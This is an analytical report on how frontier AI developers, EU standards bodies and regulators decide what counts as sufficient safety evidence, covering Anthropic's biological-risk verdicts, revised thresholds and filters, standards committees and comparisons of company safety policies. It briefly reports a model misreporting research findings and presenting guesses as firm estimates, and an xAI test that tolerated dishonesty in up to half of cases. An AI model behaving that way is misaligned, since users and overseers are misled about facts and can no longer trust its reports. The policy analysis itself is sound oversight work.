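Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It acknowledged that it was hard to be certain about CB-1 and took the cautious option, as it had with earlier models. Two of the three automated tests supported this choice.

Anthropic placed the model below the CB-2 threshold despite its notable scores on both automated tests, which the company describes as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators. The RNA test covers designing new biological sequences, and the virus-shell test covers predicting the properties of new shells. The decision depended more on four weaknesses that people found when they worked with the model. It rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported earlier research findings, and presented guesses as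 firm estimates. Reviewers found that some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten.

Anthropic argues that users need expertise to catch these mistakes, so the model can't replace the expert. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic didn't specify how rare such mistakes would have to be before they stopped being disqualifying. It had already cited the first two weaknesses in its verdict on the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, and it added the other two after testing Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, highlights how much the verdict depends on evaluations by people.

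Companies still need judgement when a tier has a numerical range. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but they applied before anyone knew the score.

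The following table separates what the Code settled from what Anthropic decided.

| Decision about biological risk | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|
| To assess the risk at all | The Code |
| To use capability tiers, with at least one not yet reached | The Code |
| Where CB-1 and CB-2 begin | Anthropic, before testing |
| Which tests to run | Anthropic, before testing, subject to the Code's demand for rigour |
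| Which scores are notable | Anthropic, before testing |
| How much weight each result gets | Anthropic, after testing |
| Which weaknesses rule out CB-2 | Anthropic, two after testing Mythos 5 and two after testing Mythos 5.1 |
| Which safeguards a CB-1 model needs | Anthropic, before testing |
| Whether to add safeguards to a model below CB-2 | Anthropic, after testing |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Anthropic, after testing |
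| To explain the decision to the AI Office | The Code |

Anthropic describes the remaining risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible". It doesn't give a probability, so nobody can compare the risk with a figure such as one death per 10 million hours of driving.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about later releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of its weaknesses. Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two are again one model with two levels of safeguards.

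Comparing each model with the last one saves work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later ones. The June verdict on Mythos 5 was already close, and Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Several modest improvements could also add up to a large one, even if no single release looked very different from the one before.

### Changes to the threshold and the safeguards

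Shortly before it assessed Mythos 5, Anthropic reworded CB-2. The threshold had asked whether a model could significantly help threat actors develop new weapons, and it now asks whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet and calls the change a weakening of the policy. He also objects that the new wording assumes scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters. By his account, the policy called the change a revision, while the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called it a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it among the policy changes as an "updated threshold".

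The new wording identifies more precisely what testers should look for, and it may describe the main obstacle correctly, but it probably also affected the result. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 while stating that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model would have been much harder to place below the earlier threshold. The Code allows providers to update their frameworks and requires them to record how and why.

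Anthropic partly made up for the higher threshold by giving Mythos 5 and its successors stronger biology safeguards than CB-1 required. These restrict access to research that could be used for both medicine and weapons. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Many of the questions were harmless, such as requests to explain a lab result. In August, Anthropic rewrote its filter rules, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the less capable model by about 85 percent.

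That figure measures how much less often the filters intervene, but not how many dangerous requests they now miss. Suppose 10,000 of a million biology requests are dangerous, and the old filters stopped all million. The new ones would stop 150,000, which could include all the dangerous requests or none. To find out, Anthropic has to test the filters against people trying to get past them. Appendix 3 requires such tests where the release decision depends on a safeguard. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the case for its safety, the provider must also update its Model Report before making the change available. The provider judges whether a change meets that threshold.

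## Who decides what counts as enough evidence?

Developers decide first, because the rules tell them to and because they know their systems best. Anthropic set its own thresholds for biological weapons, chose the tests and interpreted the scores, and the maker of a triage model would do much the same for missed patients. A developer wants to sell its product, but it also has reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity if the product causes harm. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers also decide when to stop testing and which evaluations count as conclusive, and argues that nobody holds them accountable for these decisions.

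### When company practice becomes the law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how firms respond to vague laws, mainly the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers didn't know what would satisfy a court, so personnel managers and lawyers advised them to adopt written policies and internal complaint procedures. Employers copied one another until a firm without such a procedure looked careless. Judges then began to treat the procedures as a sign of fairness, often without checking whether they worked. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help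 to determine what it requires.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* predicts something similar for AI. Suppose a government agency uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud, and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier will document how the system handles errors. When wrongly accused people complain, courts will rely on that document because they have few other ways to judge the system. The article cites the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. It argues that a published limit on errors would have forced an earlier correction. That is plausible, but only if somebody had measured the errors and acted on them.

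Companies have also begun to describe their existing practices in the language of the new rules. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI had set out how its safety and security work matched the Code. The Commission could start enforcing the duties for general-purpose models two days later.

In Edelman's account, professional networks spread practices from firm to firm. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, plays part of this role for frontier AI. It publishes reports on subjects such as how to assess dangerous capabilities. The Forum has no legal authority, but the Code defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best available. A method that the leading companies jointly recommend could therefore meet the definition almost automatically. The members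 know more than almost anyone about testing these models, but they also share an interest in methods that none of them finds too expensive.

The theory fits less well in other respects. Edelman's employers were reacting to an existing law, whereas Anthropic published its first policy with tiered safeguards in 2023, two years before the Code required risk tiers. Companies could also influence the Code while independent experts were drafting it. Model providers had workshops with the chairs that other interested groups didn't attend. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaign groups were preparing a complaint about conflicts of interest among the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

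Judicial deference, the last step in Edelman's account, requires court rulings, and the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Public bodies can also define what counts as evidence before then. Even in American employment law, federal agencies issued guidelines in 1978 under which they generally treat a gap in selection rates as evidence of discrimination if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. An employer that hires 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants fails this test, since 35 is 70 percent of 50. But the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and Just Security notes that they have produced no equivalent for machine-learning tools.

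Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe how companies can also gain authority by presenting their own evaluations as standards. They use a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a standard is technical, agreed on by experts, and usually approved by a recognised body. A company's benchmark is technical, but it may lack both the agreement and the approval. Abdu and Jacobs object that presenting benchmarks as standards shifts decisions about privacy or civil rights from specialists in those fields to specialists in AI. The objection is weaker where a company recruits the relevant specialists, as Anthropic did for biological weapons, although the company still chooses whom to ask.

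### The committee behind the European standards

For high-risk systems, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) decides how much to let the provider choose what counts as enough evidence. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021 to write the AI standards. It doesn't publish a list of its members, and participants may not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn profiles and other online material to compile its own list of 143 people involved in the committee (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

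| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

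The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who declares their membership online. But consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising committee work on LinkedIn, so the count may overstate the share of consultants.

When the campaigners first asked, the European Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a survey, launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because the survey may have counted consultants as independents. Doing the same in the campaigners' count would reduce the business share from 55 to 38 percent. The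 Commission's reply doesn't define "independents", and the survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check the categories or the response rate.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to who wins an argument. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, while the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can take part but not vote. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. An official on one national committee said that at most five people write the standards. These accounts come from anonymous interviews, so they show how a large company can gain influence but not how often it does.

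Large companies have lost at least one important dispute. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The argument delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. The Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because of how it treats risk, and JTC 21 wrote what became EN 18286. A small-business group, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

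Companies may have more influence over what the standards leave out. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said that many participants preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. The committee's draft on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. But that doesn't prove that companies caused the omission, because the Commission's own researchers doubted that a general standard could set the right level for every product.

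### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but can't overrule them. It wanted the Commission to get the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes published. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, said the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical choices.

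The Commission replied in February 2026 that the standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules. It argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It also argued that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone who wanted access could ask to take part through a national standards body, as the European Commission (2025) had already told the campaigners. The Commission also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the standards bodies, since these rules would exclude every company that makes AI systems. CEN and CENELEC pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform people, including sending a newsletter to about 500 subscribers.

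Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished and approved standards, but hadn't decided whether the same applied to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. In a request published two days later, Anjinho urged the Commission to use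 the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The Commission is free to decline them, and it had already cited EN 18286 six weeks earlier. Members of the public can currently object to a draft that lacks a limit on errors, but they can't find out who argued for leaving the limit out.

### Expertise or rule-making without accountability

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge, and that companies are the standards' main users. This argument is serious because a committee without anyone who has built a credit-scoring model could easily require a test that nobody can run, or one that any model can pass.

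Critics, including the law professor Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw, reply that the committee is also making decisions about people's rights. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Yeung and Shaw accept that the system works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety, but say it lacks adequate public scrutiny and accountability for standards that affect fundamental rights. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. EU grants help somewhat. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but the money has to cover their work on standards of every kind.

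Each side is most convincing about a different type of decision. Engineers can say how to measure a triage model's error rate for patients over 75, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how far that rate can acceptably exceed the rate for younger patients. Patients and doctors have a stronger claim to help set that limit, and legislators have the authority to set it. Adding more of these people to the committee would give it a better claim to set a limit. If the committee sets none, the provider decides, and it has even less claim to speak for patients than the committee does.

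### How the Commission interprets the rules

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. Its officials therefore can't insert a number that the committee has left out, but they can object that the draft is too vague, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is hard to apply literally to EN 18286, which is about how a company manages quality. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

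The AI Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. If it did write them, it would be responsible for any number it chose and would need the technical knowledge to defend it.

The Commission has more freedom to explain the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which requires providers to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The responsibilities fall into four types: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical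 company, the board might oversee the risk of a biological attack, a senior executive might own it, a risk team might support and monitor that executive's work, and internal auditors might assure the board that the arrangements are adequate.

The study interprets the commitment the way a lawyer interprets a statute. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of each provision. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours the interpretation that gives a rule practical effect. It then compares the result with best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for each part of the commitment and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification.

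A checklist suits this commitment because an inspector can check an organisation chart to see whether anyone holds each role. The same method would help less with Commitment 4, under which providers decide whether a risk is acceptable. A lawyer can show that a provider must give reasons for its decision, but cannot derive a probability from the word "acceptable". The study is also advice rather than law, so a provider can depart from the checklist and argue that it still meets the commitment.

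### The outside checkers

Several kinds of outside body may examine a developer's evidence, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Checker | What it judges | Source of its authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Whether certain high-risk systems meet the AI Act | Designation by a national authority | The provider usually chooses and pays it |
| Certifier | Whether a company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually accreditation, and customers' trust | It doesn't certify the product |
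| Government AI institute | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Government backing, mostly with access by agreement | It usually can't block a release |
| Private evaluator | Much the same as a government institute | Its reputation, and the Code's demand for outside evaluation | It depends on the developer for access |

Notified bodies have the strongest legal position, because a provider that needs their certificate can't sell without it. Their role also grows when standards are missing. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body. That body then must judge whether the system's accuracy is "appropriate" without the standard meant to define the word.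 A strict notified body may lose customers to a lenient one, although the national authority can withdraw a body's designation.

Government institutes don't compete for customers in this way, and they may be able to draw on classified knowledge about weapons. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The American centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government renamed it and described it as "pro-innovation". Abdu and Jacobs cite the new name as a sign of how closely officials now associate evaluations with standards. The renaming also shows that a government can change an institute's priorities even when the risks haven't changed.

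Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The Code often requires independent outside evaluation, and the AI Office has begun to decide who counts as independent. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the workshop report, which the AI Office published on 21 October. The system scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know both the subject, such as virology, and how to evaluate a model, and they should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

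The requirements for experience and independence can conflict, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for or with the companies that make them. Suppose one evaluator has tested ten frontier models but earns 40 percent of its income from a single developer, while another has no such ties and has tested none. A scoring system has to specify whether, and how far, experience can make up for financial dependence. The workshop participants suggested clarifications to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office had selected the participants partly for their experience in evaluating frontier models, so some were probably commenting on rules that would apply to themselves. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

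### What the courts can add

Courts can overrule a developer, a notified body or the Commission, but only when somebody brings a case. The EU's Court of Justice has already claimed authority over standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, so the Court can interpret it. It also expected the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest in free access to the law can outweigh the commercial interest in selling standards.

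Neither ruling settles how a judge would decide whether a triage model was accurate enough. If a cited standard applies, the provider starts with the presumption of conformity. If none does, the judge will probably hear what the provider measured, why it chose its pass mark and what its competitors do. Edelman's research suggests that judges may then accept common practice as adequate.

Courts don't have to accept common industry practice as sufficient. In 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable after two tugs lost barges of coal in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that ran the same tests as its competitors and missed a danger that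 a better test would have revealed. The injured party would have to show that the better test was available, and many of the experts who could testify about its availability work for AI developers.

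## How much do different readings of the same standard differ?

A court that judges an AI company by common industry practice must first find out what that practice is. The wide range of test hours possible under ISO 21448 is only a calculation, because carmakers have reasons to keep their real figures private. Frontier AI companies publish more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Four more joined later, and twelve companies have since published safety policies, so there are now twelve public interpretations of that promise.

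### Twelve answers to one promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies. All of them describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine define capability thresholds; by METR's count, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA define none. Nine state conditions for stopping a release, eight for stopping development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

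A count of this kind does not distinguish vague promises from precise ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the detail by scoring each policy from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

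The gap between 34 and 54 percent is the more useful result because it shows that the companies are specific about different things. If one company had the most detailed policy on every point, the two figures would be the same. Amazon scored 74 percent on describing how it protects its models from theft, while Naver and xAI scored zero. On how often to test, Anthropic scored 100 percent and Naver 90, because Naver aimed to test every three months or whenever performance had risen sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less.

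The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a short policy does badly. A company can also get full marks for a precise limit that is far too high, because the scores don't measure whether a threshold is any good. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 percent against 20, but two other rankings put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher. The Index has 33 indicators in six areas, including safety research and reports on individual models, which Stelling and colleagues left out. Meta's policy had more explicit commitments, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "if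 deemed necessary". A regulator who wanted to know which company was more careful would therefore get a different answer depending on whether it counted written commitments or safety work.

### One risk, six companies

Cyberattack is the easiest risk to compare because most of the companies cover it and many of the tests are public. Most of the table's thresholds and all of its tests come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which records the thresholds that members of this industry body had in January 2026. The consequences come from the policies and from studies of them. Meta and Microsoft have revised their policies since January.

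| Company | Threshold | Public tests cited | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Materially helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them | CTIBench, Cybench, CyberMetric, SECURE | "Appropriate safeguards" |
| Anthropic | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy; a separate compliance framework covers cyber offence | CyberGym, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified | None fixed in the policy |
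| Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | SWE-bench Verified | A safety case before wide release, and stronger protection against theft |
| Meta | Automates a break-in to a fully patched company network, or causes one of two other outcomes | CyberSecEval 4, Cybench | At the high tier, no release; since April 2026, release if safeguards cut the risk to moderate |
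| Microsoft | High tier: meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | SecBench | Safeguards chosen according to the tier |
| OpenAI | High tier: automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

The companies disagree on whom the model has to help. Amazon assumes a user with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while Microsoft assumes one who may know less. OpenAI doesn't mention a person, since the model might do all the work itself. A model that helps a competent student become a dangerous hacker but doesn't help a beginner could cross Amazon's threshold and stay below Microsoft's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises thresholds that don't specify the attacker's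 skill, because a company may then test its model without an expert user and underestimate the risk.

The tests overlap even less than the thresholds. Of the nine public benchmarks in the table, seven appear beside only one company, including the only one listed for Microsoft. The other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, appear beside three companies each. The Forum's list is incomplete, and companies also run private tests. But readers can't use this list to compare all six models on one public test, and none of the thresholds in the table includes a score.

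The Forum nevertheless sees an emerging consensus. Most of its members' thresholds describe a model that either significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks by itself. Members therefore largely agree on what to worry about, but not on where the threshold lies or how to show that a model has crossed it. The Forum says that developers have to use their own judgement about what "significant" help is, that there is limited agreement on what counts as good security in a target, and that nobody knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

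### The same model on both sides of a line

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI into a common unit, the harm a model can be expected to add in a year. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Once the harm that would have happened without AI is subtracted, OpenAI's high tier and Google's threshold describe roughly the same danger. OpenAI's tier depends on what the model can do, while Google's threshold depends on the harm that follows, so a model can reach OpenAI's tier without reaching Google's threshold.

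A model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably protected companies falls in OpenAI's high tier. If criminals used it for 1,000 extra attacks a year, and one in ten succeeded and cost the victim $1 million, the added harm would be $100 million a year. With 50,000 extra attacks, it would be $5 billion. Google's threshold might apply only in the second case, but neither case can be settled because Google's policy doesn't give a figure for "severe scale".

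Even if a standard gave a figure, people could still interpret it differently, because they disagree about how much cybercrime there already is. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a company decided that a 1 percent rise in cybercrime was severe, its limit would be $5 billion using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI total. Anterola and colleagues prefer the worldwide estimate because many victims never report their losses. They describe their other inputs, such as success rates, as their own illustrative assumptions, so their model is better for showing where two thresholds give different results than for estimating how often they do.

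For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to derive a common minimum at all.

### Help compared with what?

Some thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could already do, and the result varies heavily with the starting point. OpenAI's April 2025 policy measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI, and Amazon compares with "other publicly available research or tools". Under its 2025 policy, Meta considered whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

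Suppose 2 in 100 beginners could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 8 in 100 could do it with today's free AI models, and 10 in 100 could do it with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but only a quarter more likely than it is with the free models. Two companies could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree about whether the increase is large, because they compared the new model with different tools.

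*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing each model with earlier AI can gradually lead people to accept a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. If five successive models each raise the success rate by a quarter, the rate roughly triples. One argument for comparing with earlier AI is that keeping a new model off the market prevents little harm if a free one already gives the same help.

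Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the two comparisons at different steps. Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold by comparing it against a world without generative AI. When it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore make a Google release more acceptable even though Google's threshold hasn't changed.

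The clearest difference in numbers concerns AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's critical tier applies when a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. Google's policy once gave "2x" as an example of substantial acceleration, but now refers only to "historical rates". If the rate of progress tripled and stayed there, Anthropic's threshold would apply, OpenAI's critical tier wouldn't, and Google would have to decide whether its own did. The practical difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI also has a lower tier that applies once a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant.

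### How one company's reading changes

Companies also change their own readings. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' policies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in a way that mattered, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

Readers often couldn't learn about the changes from the company's own account of the revision. Where a company published one, 30 percent of the important changes, including new commitments, were missing from it. For another 34 percent, the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject but didn't make clear what had changed or in which direction. Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one.

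Meta announced its change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft now reviews its policy at least every twelve months instead of every six, and described this as aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU's Code of Practice requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have relaxed its schedule to match the legal minimum. Naver had scored well for its testing schedule, but in July 2026 it replaced that schedule with assessments before and after launch.

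xAI made the most revealing change. Its policy had allowed a release only if the model was dishonest in less than half of the cases on a test called MASK. In June 2026 the company replaced this with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The new text is closer to the wording of the Code, and it has lost its number. The old number was a lax one, since a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and pass, but a reader could see that it was lax.

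This kind of drift persists over time and under a shared method. Zhu's categories record only the direction of a change, not its merit, so some of the weaker commitments may be better ones if a company found that an early promise was impractical or aimed at the wrong danger.

### Whether two readers agree

Readers of the same policy can disagree about whether it sets a threshold at all. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a paragraph on cyber operations stating that "the exact Capability Threshold" was "not clear at present". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, listed that paragraph as Anthropic's cyber threshold. METR described it as a subject needing further investigation, and Anterola and colleagues recorded that Anthropic had no threshold. The last two readings fit the text better, because the Forum presented the paragraph as firmer than it was.

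Anthropic dropped cyber operations from the policy in February 2026. According to Zhu, when Anthropic described that revision, it did not identify that it had removed its commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and cyber operations had been the only item on the list. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its separate compliance framework, so someone who read only one of the two documents would misunderstand what the company does.

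Zhu's study also tested how well readers agree. Claude, an AI model, first classified the commitments under written rules, and Zhu then checked and corrected its classifications. Two other Claude models independently classified a sample of 50 commitments. The study measures their agreement with the final classification on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Question about a commitment | First reader | Second reader |
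|---|---|---|
| Did it change in a way that matters? | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Did it become stronger or weaker, disappear or stay? | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Did the company announce the change fully, partly or not at all? | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The readers agreed almost completely on what had happened to the text, but much less on whether the company had been open about it. Most disagreements were about where "partly" ends and "fully" begins, a boundary like the one between some help and "significant" help.

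These figures probably overstate how consistently readers would apply the rules. All the readers were versions of Claude, which may read text in similar ways, and no person classified the commitments independently of Zhu. Claude is also made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. People can disagree much more when they judge a model instead of a text, as Anthropic's chemists did when they rated Mythos 5.1. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so their published figures don't show how much their first readings differed.

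Safety cases also use terms inconsistently, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this prevents organisations' safety claims from being compared. One team may call a model robust because it copes with misspelt requests, and another because hired experts failed to get past its filters. Both safety cases would contain the claim "the model is robust", but a buyer would learn very little from comparing them. Lee and colleagues propose a common vocabulary with seven families of evidence, ranging from tests and expert opinion to mathematical proof. This would show a regulator that two companies had supported the same claim with different kinds of evidence, but not how much of either kind is enough.

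### Where the differences come from

Some differences come from the products themselves. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model anyone can download may do more harm than the same model behind a company's filters, because users can retrain it to remove the safeguards. A company that gives away its models therefore has reason to act at a lower level of ability than one that serves a few vetted customers. Google's policy similarly treats small private releases as less risky than large public ones. But the biggest companies sell general-purpose models to the public for much the same purposes, so product differences can hardly explain why one company measures a model's help relative to 2021 and another relative to today.

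Other differences may come from how much risk a company will accept. In the 2025 policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The money figures are at least a hundred times apart, but they don't show which company is more cautious, because neither said how likely such harm would have to be before it acted. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths both amount to ten expected deaths.

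None of the twelve companies in the study stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or described how it had arrived at one. All scored below 25 percent on this part of the assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that these policies typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

Many of the differences have no stated reason. Most companies don't explain why they cover some risks and leave out others. Cohere is an exception, since it excludes the risk of AI systems copying themselves because it considers the research too immature. Readers can check that reason, even if they disagree with it. Companies usually give no reason for choosing Cybench over CyberGym, or an undergraduate over a beginner. They may have good reasons that they keep private, perhaps because publishing them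 would help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell whether a choice was considered or arbitrary.

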